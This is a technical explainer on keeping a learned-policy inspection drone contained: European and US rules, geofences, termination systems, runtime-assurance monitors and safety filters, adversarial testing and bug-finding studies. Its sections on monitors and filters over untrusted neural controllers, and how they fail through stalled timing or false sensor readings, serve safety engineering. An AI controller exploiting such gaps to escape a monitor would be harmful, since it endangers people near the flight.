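European rules require some of this independence for some flights. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA publishes “simplified enhanced containment” drone provisions*, drones that fly near densely populated areas or airports need "enhanced containment" unless they already have approval for high-risk environments. EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

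sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021) reproduces the conditions. The probability that the drone leaves its operational volume must be acceptable for the risk involved. No single failure, in the drone or in any external system that supports it, may take it beyond the ground buffer around that volume. If an error in some software or electronics could directly take the drone beyond the buffer, its developers must have followed a standard or method that EASA accepts.

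ArduPilot's fence alone would have difficulty meeting the last two conditions. The same position estimate guides the drone and triggers the fence, so one fault in it could steer the drone off the site and keep the fence from detecting the crossing.

The simplest way to comply is with a flight termination system. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022), available on the UK CAA's website, requires that the remote pilot can force the drone down and prevent it from travelling sideways under power. The means of doing this and the way the pilot activates it must both be independent of the automatic flight control and guidance system. A motor-stop switch on the pilot's ordinary radio usually acts through the flight controller, so it would probably not qualify.

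If a person activates the system, the buffer has to allow for reaction time. At 2.5 m/s, a drone travels 5 m during a pilot's 2 s reaction and another 6 m while falling from 30 m, for a total of 11 m. At 10 m/s, the total is 45 m.

Operators can declare that they comply if their drone is no larger than 3 m, has no more than 34 kJ of energy and operates at SAIL II, the second-lowest of six levels on the European risk scale, according to Unmanned Airspace. The inspection drone would easily meet the size and energy limits, since even a fall from 30 m at full speed gives it only about 0.7 kJ. A builder who prefers another approach needs a design verification report from EASA, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* (2022). In its replies to comments on the draft, EASA accepted that a builder could instead show that no single failure leads to an escape,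 but left this option outside its simplified method.

A draft European standard for flight termination reached its formal vote in April 2026, according to the Slovenian standards body (SIST, *Aerospace series*, 2026). The summary in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* describes requirements for independence from other aircraft systems, but the draft excludes IT security. A termination device could therefore meet the standard and still accept new settings from the companion, so the builder would have to prevent this separately.

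National rules can also differ. *UAS AltMoC–001 SORA Containment Risk Assessment*, from Switzerland's aviation office (FOCA), changes the conditions that trigger enhanced containment. A builder should ask the relevant authority which version applies before designing the hardware.

### Rules in the United States

A US crew that keeps the inspection drone in sight would normally fly under Part 107, the rules for small drones. Young and colleagues point out that most of these rules restrict how the drone is flown, for example by limiting its altitude to 400 ft and its speed to 87 knots, and few concern its design. Neither limit would keep the drone away from a street 30 m from the façade.

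Ryan reports that the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version of Part 108, its rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. When the FAA reopened comments in January, it asked about right of way and equipment that makes aircraft detectable to one another, not about containment. US builders can follow ASTM's standard in the meantime, but they do not yet know what the final rule will require of an onboard limit.

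### If ArduPilot counts as untrusted

ASTM calls the part that needs bounding a "complex function", a term that covers any function, algorithm, component or system that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance. Design assurance is the formal process of specifying, testing and documenting a system in proportion to the harm its failure could cause. A learned policy fits this definition of a complex function, and so does ArduPilot unless the version on the drone has gone through that process.

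ArduPilot has flown on a great many vehicles. ASTM recognises the value of mature software with a long service history, but as a reason to use it on the untrusted side, with trusted parts around it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the bounded function's job would require. If leaving the site could kill someone in the street, the fence has to meet the assurance level for keeping the vehicle inside. ArduPilot's readable code and years of flights count in its favour, but they may not satisfy an assessor who has to apply this rule.

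How much independence an assessor requires can depend on where the drone flies. Over an empty quarry, a drone that crosses its fence may endanger nobody, so the safety assessment might accept ArduPilot's own fence. Beside a busy street, the assessor could reasonably require a simpler device, separate from ArduPilot, with its own position source and its own way to stop the motors.

The recovery function must also be trusted, so ArduPilot's braking and landing modes would not qualify. That leaves cutting the power, perhaps with a parachute. For the inspection drone, this can protect the street if the terminate boundary is far enough inside the site and nobody is below. The drone would still hit the façade on the way down, because from 3 m away at 2.5 m/s it reaches the wall in 1.2 s, about half the time it takes to fall from 30 m. The builder would need either a flight controller with the required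 assurance or an assessor's agreement that a 6 J impact with the wall, followed by a fall onto closed ground, is acceptable.

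## Adding a checker that sees more than the flight controller

A fence, a speed limit and a termination device respond only to the drone's own position and motion, so none of them can stop the inspection drone before it hits scaffolding that a crew put up overnight. A rangefinder wired to the flight controller helps a little, but it measures along one line, and ArduPilot may ignore it when the policy sends velocity commands. A builder can add a checker, a separate program with its own sensors that tests the policy's commands before they reach the flight controller.

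### Switching to a backup in time

This approach is generally called runtime assurance. A trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and overrides it before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The best-known form, Simplex, has much the same parts as the design in ASTM F3269. An untrusted controller normally flies the vehicle, a simple backup controller can take over to keep it safe, and a monitor switches between them. For the inspection drone, the backup could brake to a hover.

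F-16s carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the pilot as the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 ft above the ground. Its monitor compares the predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map, so it needs no camera, but the map would not show a crane that had just been put up.

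The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) gives the example of a rover whose backup applies full braking. The backup can avoid a collision only if it takes over while the stopping distance, v²/(2a), is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. This condition is the braking rule without the delay term.

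A real monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. Suppose it runs every 0.1 s and the inspection drone is flying toward the façade at 5 m/s. The drone needs 6.5 m to stop, but a monitor that switches to the backup only when the drone is within 6.5 m of the façade may act too late, because the drone can pass that distance just after a check. It is safer to predict the drone's position two periods ahead, which leaves time for the next check and for the backup to start.

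In those 0.2 s, a faulty policy could lean the drone 30° toward the wall, and the drone would keep accelerating through the 0.3 s braking delay. It would reach 7.8 m/s and need 15.5 m in all to stop. If the flight controller caps the speed at 5 m/s, the total falls to 7.5 m, which roughly halves the range at which the checker has to detect the wall.

### What the designer has to prove

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, set out conditions under which a Simplex design keeps a vehicle safe:

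- From any safe state, the backup keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it is in control.
- From any state in which the monitor hands control back, no sequence of commands can make the vehicle unsafe within two check periods.
- The monitor, the backup and the untrusted controller each run at least once per check period.

If these conditions hold and the vehicle starts in a safe state with the backup in control, it stays safe. The proof assumes nothing about the policy except the range of commands it can send, so a builder can retrain the policy without repeating the proof.

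The first condition is hard to meet because a hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs low. Desai and colleagues therefore added a separate monitor for battery charge. The monitor starts a landing when the remaining charge, minus the most the drone could use before the backup acts, is less than the charge needed to land from maximum height.

The second condition determines when the policy may resume. Suppose the backup has stopped the inspection drone 3 m from the façade. Even if the policy immediately commands full acceleration toward the wall, the drone will travel only 2.3 m before it stops again, so the monitor can safely return control. But a policy that still fails to detect the wall will repeat the same command, and the drone will keep lurching forward and braking. A latched design prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a release condition is met. For example,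 the monitor could require the pilot's approval after the second takeover in a minute.

Proving in advance that the backup is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for this proof by checking each escape plan during operation. The backup proposes a plan, which is a sequence of commands that begins with the policy's next command and brings the vehicle to a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a stop. The monitor simulates the whole plan and stores it if every step is safe. If a later plan fails the test, or the test takes too long, the vehicle follows the last stored plan.

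In a simulated test with 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision. With the monitor, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 ft (457 m) apart. But the method needs an accurate model of the vehicle. If the model leaves out a wind that halves the drone's braking, a stored plan that should stop 2 m from the wall may hit it.

### A filter that corrects commands gradually

Simplex either leaves the policy in full control or takes control away completely. This is awkward for a drone working close to a wall, because the monitor may keep interrupting the policy. A *safety filter* instead changes each command only as much as needed to keep the vehicle in its safe set.

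The calculation starts with the distance that would be left over if the drone braked now:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed toward it and a is the planned braking. The filter limits how quickly h may shrink:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here, ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. The value of h is allowed to shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero.

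Let b be the braking that the filter allows or demands, with a negative value meaning acceleration toward the wall. The distance d shrinks at v metres per second, while the braking distance shrinks at vb/a. This gives

ḣ = −v + vb/a

and the filter's condition becomes

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

Suppose the inspection drone is 8 m from the façade and flying toward it at 5 m/s, with a = 2.5 m/s² and α = 1 per second. It needs 5 m to stop, so h is 3 m and b must be at least 1 m/s². If the policy commands 2 m/s² of braking, the filter passes the command unchanged. If the policy commands constant speed or acceleration, the filter substitutes braking of exactly 1 m/s². With velocity commands sent ten times a second, the filter lowers the first command from 5 to 4.9 m/s.

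The constant α sets how early the filter acts. At 5 m/s, the filter starts braking 10 m from the wall if α is 1, and 7.5 m from the wall if α is 2. The formula omits the 0.3 s delay. If h allows for the 1.5 m the drone flies in that time, the braking required at 8 m rises to about 1.5 m/s².

All of this depends on an accurate value of d. If the sensor reads 20 m instead of 8 m, h appears to be 15 m and b can be as low as −5 m/s². The filter then permits acceleration toward the wall at 5 m/s², close to the maximum for a 30° lean. If the policy accelerates as hard as the filter allows and the sensor recovers after half a second, the drone is then about 5 m from the wall at 6.3 m/s and needs 8 m to stop. Even if it brakes immediately, it hits the wall at about 3.8 m/s.

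A filter can also hide a policy's mistakes during training. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum. In one method, the backup's command replaced each dangerous command, and the controllers learned from the replacements. After training, these controllers still issued a dangerous command in each of 1,000 test runs, while controllers penalized for their own dangerous commands issued none. A policy trained with the filter on may therefore be unsafe to fly with the filter off.

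### SOTER and the backup that ran too late

Desai and colleagues tested their conditions on a drone that patrolled a simulated city under PX4 flight software. SOTER, their programming framework, used separate monitors for the route planner, the flying and the battery. The team left out wind, gave the drone a map of every obstacle and assumed an accurate state estimate, so the experiment tested the switching but not the perception.

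The monitors slow the flight somewhat, but much less than using the backup controller alone. One circuit took an average of 10 s with the untrusted controller, which sometimes hit obstacles, and 24 s with the backup. With SOTER switching between them, it took 14 s.

In a longer test, the simulated drone flew for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 km. Backups took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, and the untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had decided to switch, but the computer had not run the backup in time.

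The proof assumes that the backup runs once per check period. The software broke that condition, so the crashes do not contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues had used ordinary operating-system timers, which can stall much as Linux did in the timing test described earlier. They believed a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes.

On the inspection drone, the flight controller should therefore do the braking, since its control loops already run on time. The drone also has to stop if the checker stalls. The gateway could pass the policy's commands only while it receives a fresh "clear" message from the checker, perhaps every 0.1 s. If two messages in a row fail to arrive, the gateway commands a stop. It has to send that command itself, because ArduPilot's position targets do not expire.

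### Two quadcopters with a checker on board

In May 2022, Llanes, Abate and Coogan of Georgia Tech presented *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, which describes a filter they put on two real 700 g quadcopters. Each had the same two-computer layout as the inspection drone, with a Jetson TX2 sending rotation rates and total thrust to a flight controller running PX4.

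The simple filter above does not work well with thrust and rotation-rate commands, because a level quadcopter must tilt before either can change its sideways acceleration. Llanes and colleagues instead predicted where the drones could be over the next second if a backup controller took over. The backup acted like a damped spring that pulled the pair toward a separation of 1 m horizontally and 1 m vertically. Their filter changed the commands just enough to keep the backup available as an escape.

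The calculation usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds and ran 100 times a second. In the test, an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point. The filter let them approach it but kept them a safe distance apart.

This shows that a small onboard computer can run such a filter fast enough to correct rotation-rate commands. But the conditions were very favourable. Motion-capture cameras around the room supplied the positions, and the drones moved in a single vertical plane. The filter also ran on the same computer as the unsafe controller, so a computer crash could have stopped both.

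The safety calculation allowed for almost no wind. It assumed unexplained horizontal accelerations of at most half a millionth of a metre per second squared. If the inspection drone has to lean 15° to resist a wind, that wind produces about 2.6 m/s², roughly five million times as much. A larger allowance would widen the range of predicted positions and make the filter act earlier.

Extending the method from two dimensions to three would also take much more computation. It describes the pair of drones with eight numbers and tests all 256 corners of an eight-dimensional box. Adding another direction of movement and another tilt angle for each drone raises this to 13 numbers and 8,192 corners. Other methods may scale better, but a builder cannot assume that a filter that works in two dimensions will run as fast in three.

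### An aircraft that steered by camera

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-systems company, addressed the perception problem more directly in a demonstration built on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the demonstration, in which a neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The estimate guided the steering.

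Boeing's requirement for its taxiing network was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Several monitors in the Collins design estimated the same sideways error by other means:

| Monitor | How it works | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time | Preferred estimate |
| Conventional vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | Replaces GPS when GPS is missing or less accurate |
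| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | Covers gaps when neither of the others works |
| Network confidence | Tests whether an image resembles the training data | Helps decide when to resume after slowing or stopping |

A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and another module used that estimate to command normal speed, a lower speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

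The inertial monitor shows that a backup measurement may only need to stay accurate long enough for the aircraft to stop. With the accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² used earlier, the monitor's position error reaches 1.5 m after about 8 seconds. That is not enough time to taxi to the gate, but an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops in 5 seconds.

To create a realistic fault, the team trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 16:00, then trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The presentation gives no error figures or failure rates, so it supports the design but does not establish how reliable it is.

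The monitors measured the same quantity as the network, but the aircraft may still have needed the network because checking requires less accuracy than steering. If a monitor's error is at most 0.5 m, it can enforce a 1.5 m limit by stopping the aircraft whenever its estimate exceeds 1 m. But steering by that monitor might make the aircraft wander noticeably.

By 2023 the company was demonstrating a checker for mid-air collisions. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a neural planner and a conventional backup planner that each proposed a way around another aircraft. A monitor predicted both paths and chose between them, and the team again included a deliberately defective network. The other aircraft's position came from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, so the monitor did not have to recognise anything in an image. ADS-B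 would not help a monitor detect obstacles such as scaffolding, which do not broadcast their positions.

### Newer checkers and general-purpose robot models

Recent work has brought similar checks closer to ordinary use. AAM International's *Vigilant Aerospace Advances Autonomous Airspace Safety with Onboard Detect-and-Avoid Flight Milestones* (2026) describes flight tests of a single-board computer that tracks nearby aircraft and projects their paths. The computer calculates avoidance commands with ACAS-X, a family of algorithms that the FAA provides, and sends the commands directly to the drone's autopilot. This is a company's account of its own product, so it is better evidence that the equipment flew than of how often it would prevent a collision. The X-62A tests published in 2026 also used a filter that changed commands gradually, but its limits were on the aircraft's own load, altitude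 and position.

The same kind of filter can act as a safety layer for a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter needs only the proposed movement, the vehicle's state and the distances to obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying it does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex. This is a considerable advantage when the controller is a very large model that its developers often retrain.

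The filter has to run faster than the model. The vision-language model on Tayar and colleagues' drone took about 0.79 s to answer, and the inspection drone flies about 2 m in that time even at 2.5 m/s. A filter that checked only new answers would miss a wall that came into range between answers. The filter should keep testing the current command against new distance readings, perhaps 50 times a second.

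Such a layer also covers only hazards that a designer can express as distances, speeds or forces. A robot arm can pour water over a laptop without colliding with anything. A drone told to inspect "the brick building" can fly safely around the wrong one. The fixed box that limited goals on Tayar and colleagues' drone had the same limitation.

### Who checks the checker

The identical-inputs argument does not apply to a checker that detects obstacles, because its readings differ between a wall and an open street. But the checker has to interpret those readings. Cofer's 2023 presentation describes perception as both a strong point of neural networks and the hardest part to verify. If the checker uses a neural network to find obstacles in camera images, the builder has two networks whose mistakes nobody can fully predict.

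*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) trains the monitor itself and reports that the learned switch consistently outperformed a hand-engineered one in experiments. That may be useful, but better average performance does not establish a bound. The reason for using a monitor was that engineers could examine its rule for every input, and that is lost with a learned switch.

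The checker can still add protection if it fails in different conditions from the policy. Suppose the policy misses the wall on 1 approach in 1,000 and the checker misses it on 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss it on 1 approach in 100,000. If half of the policy's failures occur at windows where the checker also fails, both miss it on about 1 in 2,000. A second network that uses the same camera and similar training images could easily share more than half of the policy's failures. A laser scanner or radar complements a camera better, and the builder should test the two sensors together at glass, in low sun and in rain.

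The checker can also have a simpler task than the policy. It only has to detect whether anything solid lies within the stopping distance, while the policy has to identify what is in view and choose where to fly next. A depth sensor can detect an obstacle without recognising it, so a person, a branch and a scaffolding pole all count. This works for large, opaque objects, but a thin cable may return too few readings, so the checker can miss it even though its rule is easy to verify.

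Finally, the checker can err on the side of stopping. A laser that receives no return may be pointing at open sky or at a window. If the checker treats every missing return as an obstacle, it catches the window but may also stop the aircraft from flying past the corner of the building. A stored outline of the building can resolve many of these cases, because the checker can treat a missing return as glass where the outline shows a wall. The outline needs a margin for position error, and it won't show a glass lift parked outside.

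False alarms limit how cautious the checker can be. At ten checks a second, a 20-minute flight includes 12,000 checks, so a false alarm on 1 check in 1,000 would stop the drone 12 times. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about one stop in 80 flights if the errors are independent, and at 2.5 m/s the drone travels only 25 cm further before it responds. But a reflection can cause false alarms on many checks in a row, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

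How many false alarms people will accept depends on what the backup does. While Auto GCAS was being developed, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where an unnecessary reopening matters far less than failing to detect a person. A brief hover is more like a door reopening, so the inspection drone's checker can err on the side of triggering one.

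The flight controller's own limits should stay in force whatever the checker reports. If the flight controller caps the speed at 2.5 m/s and the checker fails to detect a window, the drone hits the glass with about 6 J of kinetic energy. If a builder has raised the cap to 5 m/s because the checker performed well in tests, the drone can hit with 25 J.

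## Testing whether the limits hold

If the learned policy never flies the inspection drone near the fence, the flights don't test whether the fence works, because the logs would look the same with the fence switched off.

To test a bound, the builder should replace the policy with a command generator, a program that sends the worst commands the interface allows. The results don't depend on what the policy has learned, so they remain valid when the builder retrains it.

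### Generating the worst commands

The inspection drone's gateway forwards only position targets. The generator can still send them as fast as the link allows, place them a few centimetres inside the fence, or alternate between two distant points so that the drone keeps reversing. It should also try messages that the gateway ought to refuse, such as a new speed limit, a motor cut-off, and the MAVLink command that, according to ArduPilot, can turn the fence off.

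These tests might never trigger the fence's breach action, because ArduPilot rejects targets outside the fence and can plan routes around exclusion zones. The builder therefore has to test each limit with the protections that act before it switched off. For the breach action, a test script can bypass the gateway and send velocity commands that fly the vehicle straight at the fence.

In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno tested a fence on a small indoor drone by having a person steer the drone with a game controller. They argue that a person's commands are as unpredictable as a learned controller's. But unpredictable commands are not necessarily the ones most likely to break a limit, and a person could easily miss a sequence that would.

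An automated search is more thorough. *PGFuzz* (2021) describes a tool that measures how close a vehicle is to breaking a written rule, then chooses inputs that bring it closer. For the fence, the tool could measure the distance between the drone and the true boundary. If one command sequence leaves 1.2 m and a variation leaves 0.9 m, the search continues from the variation.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) sorts test runs into passes, failures and invalid runs, in which the drone never reached the condition under test. Without the third group, a drone that landed before it reached the fence would count as a pass. The builder also has to judge each run by the drone's true position. The flight controller's log holds the same position estimate that the fence uses, so if that estimate is 5 m off, the log can still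 show the drone stopping exactly where it should. A simulator can supply the true position, but a real flight needs a separate measurement, such as one from a survey-grade receiver or a camera on the ground.

### From a desktop to an open field

The cheapest tests run the real ArduPilot code on an ordinary PC. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* explains that a model of the vehicle's flight supplies the sensor data, which can include lidar and optical flow. The builder should load the real drone's settings and adjust the model until it brakes like that drone. The simulator saves changed settings in a file between runs, so one test can alter the next unless the builder clears them with the option given in ArduPilot's *Using SITL*.

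The next stage uses the real flight controller with simulated sensors. PX4's *Hardware Simulation* says this runs more of the flight code than a desktop simulation and can reveal problems that don't appear on a desktop. The builder can connect the real companion computer, gateway and cables, and measure the delays between them. ArduPilot's *Simulation on Hardware* adds that crews can check physical failsafes, such as parachutes, without risking the vehicle.

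ArduPilot's version is an imperfect test of the limits because it needs special firmware, not the build that will fly. The board also has to run the simulated physics alongside the flight code, which may change the flight code's timing. The real and simulated vehicles share one set of stored parameters, which the crew must wipe and rewrite when switching between them. A mistake in doing so could leave the drone with the wrong speed limit or no fence, so the crew should compare every setting with the tested parameter file before flying.

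Real flights come last, over an empty field, with the fence placed where crossing it would do no harm. A tether is useful for testing whether the drone stops at all, such as after the companion computer fails. The tether has to withstand the motors' full thrust of 39 N, plus the jolt when it pulls tight. It also drags on the drone, so the crew should measure stopping distances in free flight.

Chambers and colleagues tested a search-and-rescue system with the same two-computer layout, using PX4 and a Jetson companion. They tried to reproduce six faults from simulation on a real hexacopter, and four reappeared. The other two involved the fence, and in the field PX4 often registered a breach earlier than the team expected. A simulated fence test is therefore weak evidence until a real flight confirms it.

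### A test matrix for the inspection drone

The tests below assume a speed cap of 2.5 m/s and a fence 5.6 m inside the true boundary, or 9.6 m inside if the camera supplies the position. The crew does not fly in winds above 8 m/s.

| Condition | Test | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the fence | Fly at the fence at 2.5 m/s, head-on and at an angle | The drone stops within 2.6 m of the fence by its own estimate, and inside the true boundary |
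| Wind | Repeat with an 8 m/s wind blowing out of the site | The drone stops inside the true boundary |
| Delay | Flood the link with messages as the drone crosses the fence | Braking takes hold within 0.3 s |
| Lost companion | Cut the companion's power on the way to a target 2 m ahead; repeat, stopping only the policy's program | The drone stops within 2 m and starts to return or land after 20 s |
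| Drifting position | Add 0.2 m/s of drift to the camera's position | The comparison script stops the drone within 35 s, inside the true boundary |
| Blocked sensor | Cover the rangefinder in flight; repeat with its last reading frozen | The drone stops within 2.5 m of where the readings failed |
| False ground reading | Feed in a height of zero at 30 m | The motors keep running |
| Forbidden message | Send settings, fence-off and motor-off commands through the gateway | None reaches the flight controller |

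The 2.6 m comes from the braking rule with the jerk limit included. The 35 s is how long the camera takes to drift the 7 m that the comparison script can miss. When the sensor is blocked, the drone flies 0.5 m while two readings go missing and then needs 2 m to stop.

Several rows come from known failures. The false ground reading repeats the fault that shut down two Amazon drones in mid-air. The sensor row reflects *Avis* (2021), a study of ArduPilot and PX4 bug reports that treats bugs triggered by a sensor fault as a separate class. The wind row would catch a bug that *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes and ArduPilot has since fixed. The navigation code moved an imaginary reference point along the route at no less than 10% of normal speed, even when wind held the copter back, so it could mark a waypoint as reached while the copter was still hundreds of metres away.

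The stopping action also needs a test. *RouthSearch* (2025) reports that badly chosen control gains could make ArduPilot's Brake mode fail, leaving the copter circling endlessly, so the crew should repeat the fence tests after each retuning.

A fence test also needs to continue past the first breach. In *Clarification on the exact workings of the Geofence*, a user asks whether PX4's fence action triggers only once, which would let a drone keep flying outside the fence. A builder can check this on any autopilot by taking control after the first breach and continuing outward.

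Conditions can combine, for example when the companion computer fails in a strong wind. Testing every combination of the first six conditions at two levels each requires 64 tests. Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours on one computer, or one every 80 seconds. At that rate, the 64 tests would take about an hour and a half. Five levels each would require 15,625 tests and take about two weeks.

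### What a clean record proves

Suppose the drone completes 300 random runs without leaving the site. If the chance of a breach in each run is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

A system that breaches in 1% of runs would therefore pass the whole test by luck about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs give an upper limit of about 3/n on the breach rate. To bring that limit down to 1 in 100,000, the builder needs about 300,000 clean runs, which would take 278 days at 80 seconds each.

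A 1% limit is weak for a fence. If the drone reaches the fence ten times a year under similar conditions, a 1% breach rate means nearly a 10% chance of leaving the site each year. 300 runs can also easily miss a rare fault. In one of Chambers and colleagues' test series, 10 of 3,600 runs ended in a failure, though a few of these may have been false alarms. At that rate, 300 runs would show no failures 43% of the time.

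The calculation requires independent runs. A simulation that repeats the same wind, starting point and message timing will produce nearly the same flight, so 300 repeats provide little more evidence than one. The builder should randomize these conditions for each run and restart the count after any change to the firmware or settings. An automated search is better at finding faults, but its runs can't be used to calculate a percentage because it chooses each one based on the results of earlier runs.

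The limit also applies only to the conditions sampled. Chambers and colleagues found that a pilot's attempt to take over their drone during take-off could fail. Attempts failed every time in the first second, 65% of the time between one and five seconds, and never between five and ten seconds. Tests that always tried the takeover at six seconds could therefore have missed the fault, however often they were repeated.

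### Bugs in the fixed code

Engineers can read the flight controller's code and still miss its mistakes. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports that monthly scans of ArduPilot's source code found 889 defects over the four years ending in 2019. It also describes a study of 569 autopilot bugs, whose causes included wrong limits on settings, misused formulas and mismatches between software and hardware.

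Later researchers ran the code in simulators and searched for inputs that made it misbehave. *PGFuzz* found 156 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi by checking them against 56 written rules, and developers acknowledged 106 of the bugs. *ConTest* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used models from control theory to guide the search and found 253 cases in which ArduPilot or PX4 handled inputs incorrectly, 58 of them new.

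*ADGFUZZ* traces which settings and commands feed into each calculation, then varies them together. In 24-hour runs on simulated ArduPilot copters, planes and rovers, it found 87 bugs, 78 of them new. Twenty-six of the 87 could make an aircraft crash into the ground. In one case, two motor settings that were harmless alone made the copter lose thrust in flight when combined. ArduPilot's developers had confirmed 16 of the bugs for fixing when the paper appeared. A gateway that blocks changes to settings would keep the companion computer from triggering many of these bugs, though the builder could still trigger one by accident during setup.

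Liang, Li and colleagues reported in *Mission (Im)Possible* (October 2026) that a team of AI agents had found 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot. One agent followed each MAVLink command through the code and proposed possible faults. A second wrote simulator tests for them, and a third checked the flight logs. The agents proposed 428 faults, but 235 needed hardware that the simulator lacked. Of the remaining 193, the third agent rejected 46 and human experts rejected another 40. Merging two pairs of duplicates left 105.

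Eight of the flaws were failures to enforce a safeguard. In PX4, an operator could upload a new no-fly zone during a mission, and the drone would accept it and then fly into it, because the software did not reliably recheck the loaded route. A PX4 drone in a narrow gap between two no-fly zones could also bounce between them, as each recovery manoeuvre pushed it into the other. ArduPilot had a different fault, in which a debugging command addressed to another component could halt the flight controller's own software. A gateway that blocks only messages addressed to the flight controller would let that command through.

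These counts are not failure rates per flight, and they cannot be added together because the studies overlap and define bugs differently. Ordinary testing still seems to miss many such faults. A search by Chambers and colleagues found eight real faults in their system, seven of which involved changes of flight mode or state. The system's developers had found only one of the eight in 18 months, despite hundreds of real flights and thousands of hours of simulation. In a field test of another fault, the drone switched rapidly between landing and following the companion computer's old target, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash.

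### The report of a missing backup fence

Some apparent bugs turn out to be misunderstandings. In *Geofence breach no backup fences*, Tom reported that ArduPilot's backup fence had worked in version 4.5.7 but not in versions 4.6 to 4.6.3 or the development version of 4.7. His copter braked at the first fence, but after he took over, he flew up to 200 m beyond it with no further response.

One reply said that an update had broken the backup fence, but a developer tested it and found that it worked in a simple case. Tom's screenshot showed a polygon fence, and ArduPilot creates backup fences only for the cylinder around home. Tom agreed that he must have had the cylinder switched on in his earlier tests. The thread therefore doesn't confirm that an update broke anything. The developer suggested correcting the documentation and mentioned recent work that might allow backup fences for polygons.

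The mistake was easy to make because ArduPilot's page on polygon and circular zones describes backup fences without mentioning the restriction. An inspection drone with a polygon fence should not rely on a backup fence. Tom's flights also suggest that ArduPilot's block on mode changes outside the fence does not stop the pilot from taking over.

### What a formal proof adds

Three hundred runs test 300 command sequences, whereas a proof can cover every sequence that meets its assumptions. Proving all of ArduPilot correct would be an enormous job, but it is feasible to prove the correctness of a small monitor that switches to a backup controller.

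Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule for such designs using a computer program that checks each step of the proof. To apply the rule, a designer has to prove that the vehicle stays safe between checks and that the backup can still keep it safe whenever the monitor switches. These conditions are much like SOTER's. In one example, a drone follows another without getting too close. The proof assumes that both drones' speeds stay within known limits and that the follower brakes at a constant rate. While working on it, the designers found that they also had to limit the time between checks for the proof to work.

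The follower in that example starts braking at full strength as soon as the backup takes over, but the inspection drone takes another 0.3 s to do so. A proof that left out this delay could be valid and still not apply to the real drone. The same is true of a proof that assumes exact positions if the drone's GPS is 3 m off.

The monitor's code also has to match the rule that the designer proved. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks this for Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors. Copilot translates each monitor into C code, and the tool proves that the two versions give the same outputs for the same inputs. During development, it revealed several bugs in the translation, including one that made a function return 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. The tool cannot show that the rule itself is right, so it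 would not catch a fence that the designer entered 10 m too far out.

Correct code can still run too late. De Niza and colleagues used a mathematical solver to check each command, but they could not guarantee how long each check would take. They added a second safeguard that commanded a hover just before each deadline, and it kept the drone inside the fence when the solver was slow.

A proof and a test programme work best together. If the proof covers every command sequence the policy might send, the crew can concentrate on testing the proof's assumptions about top speed, braking, delay, position error and the time between checks. These are much easier to measure than the effect of every sequence.

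### A model safety claim

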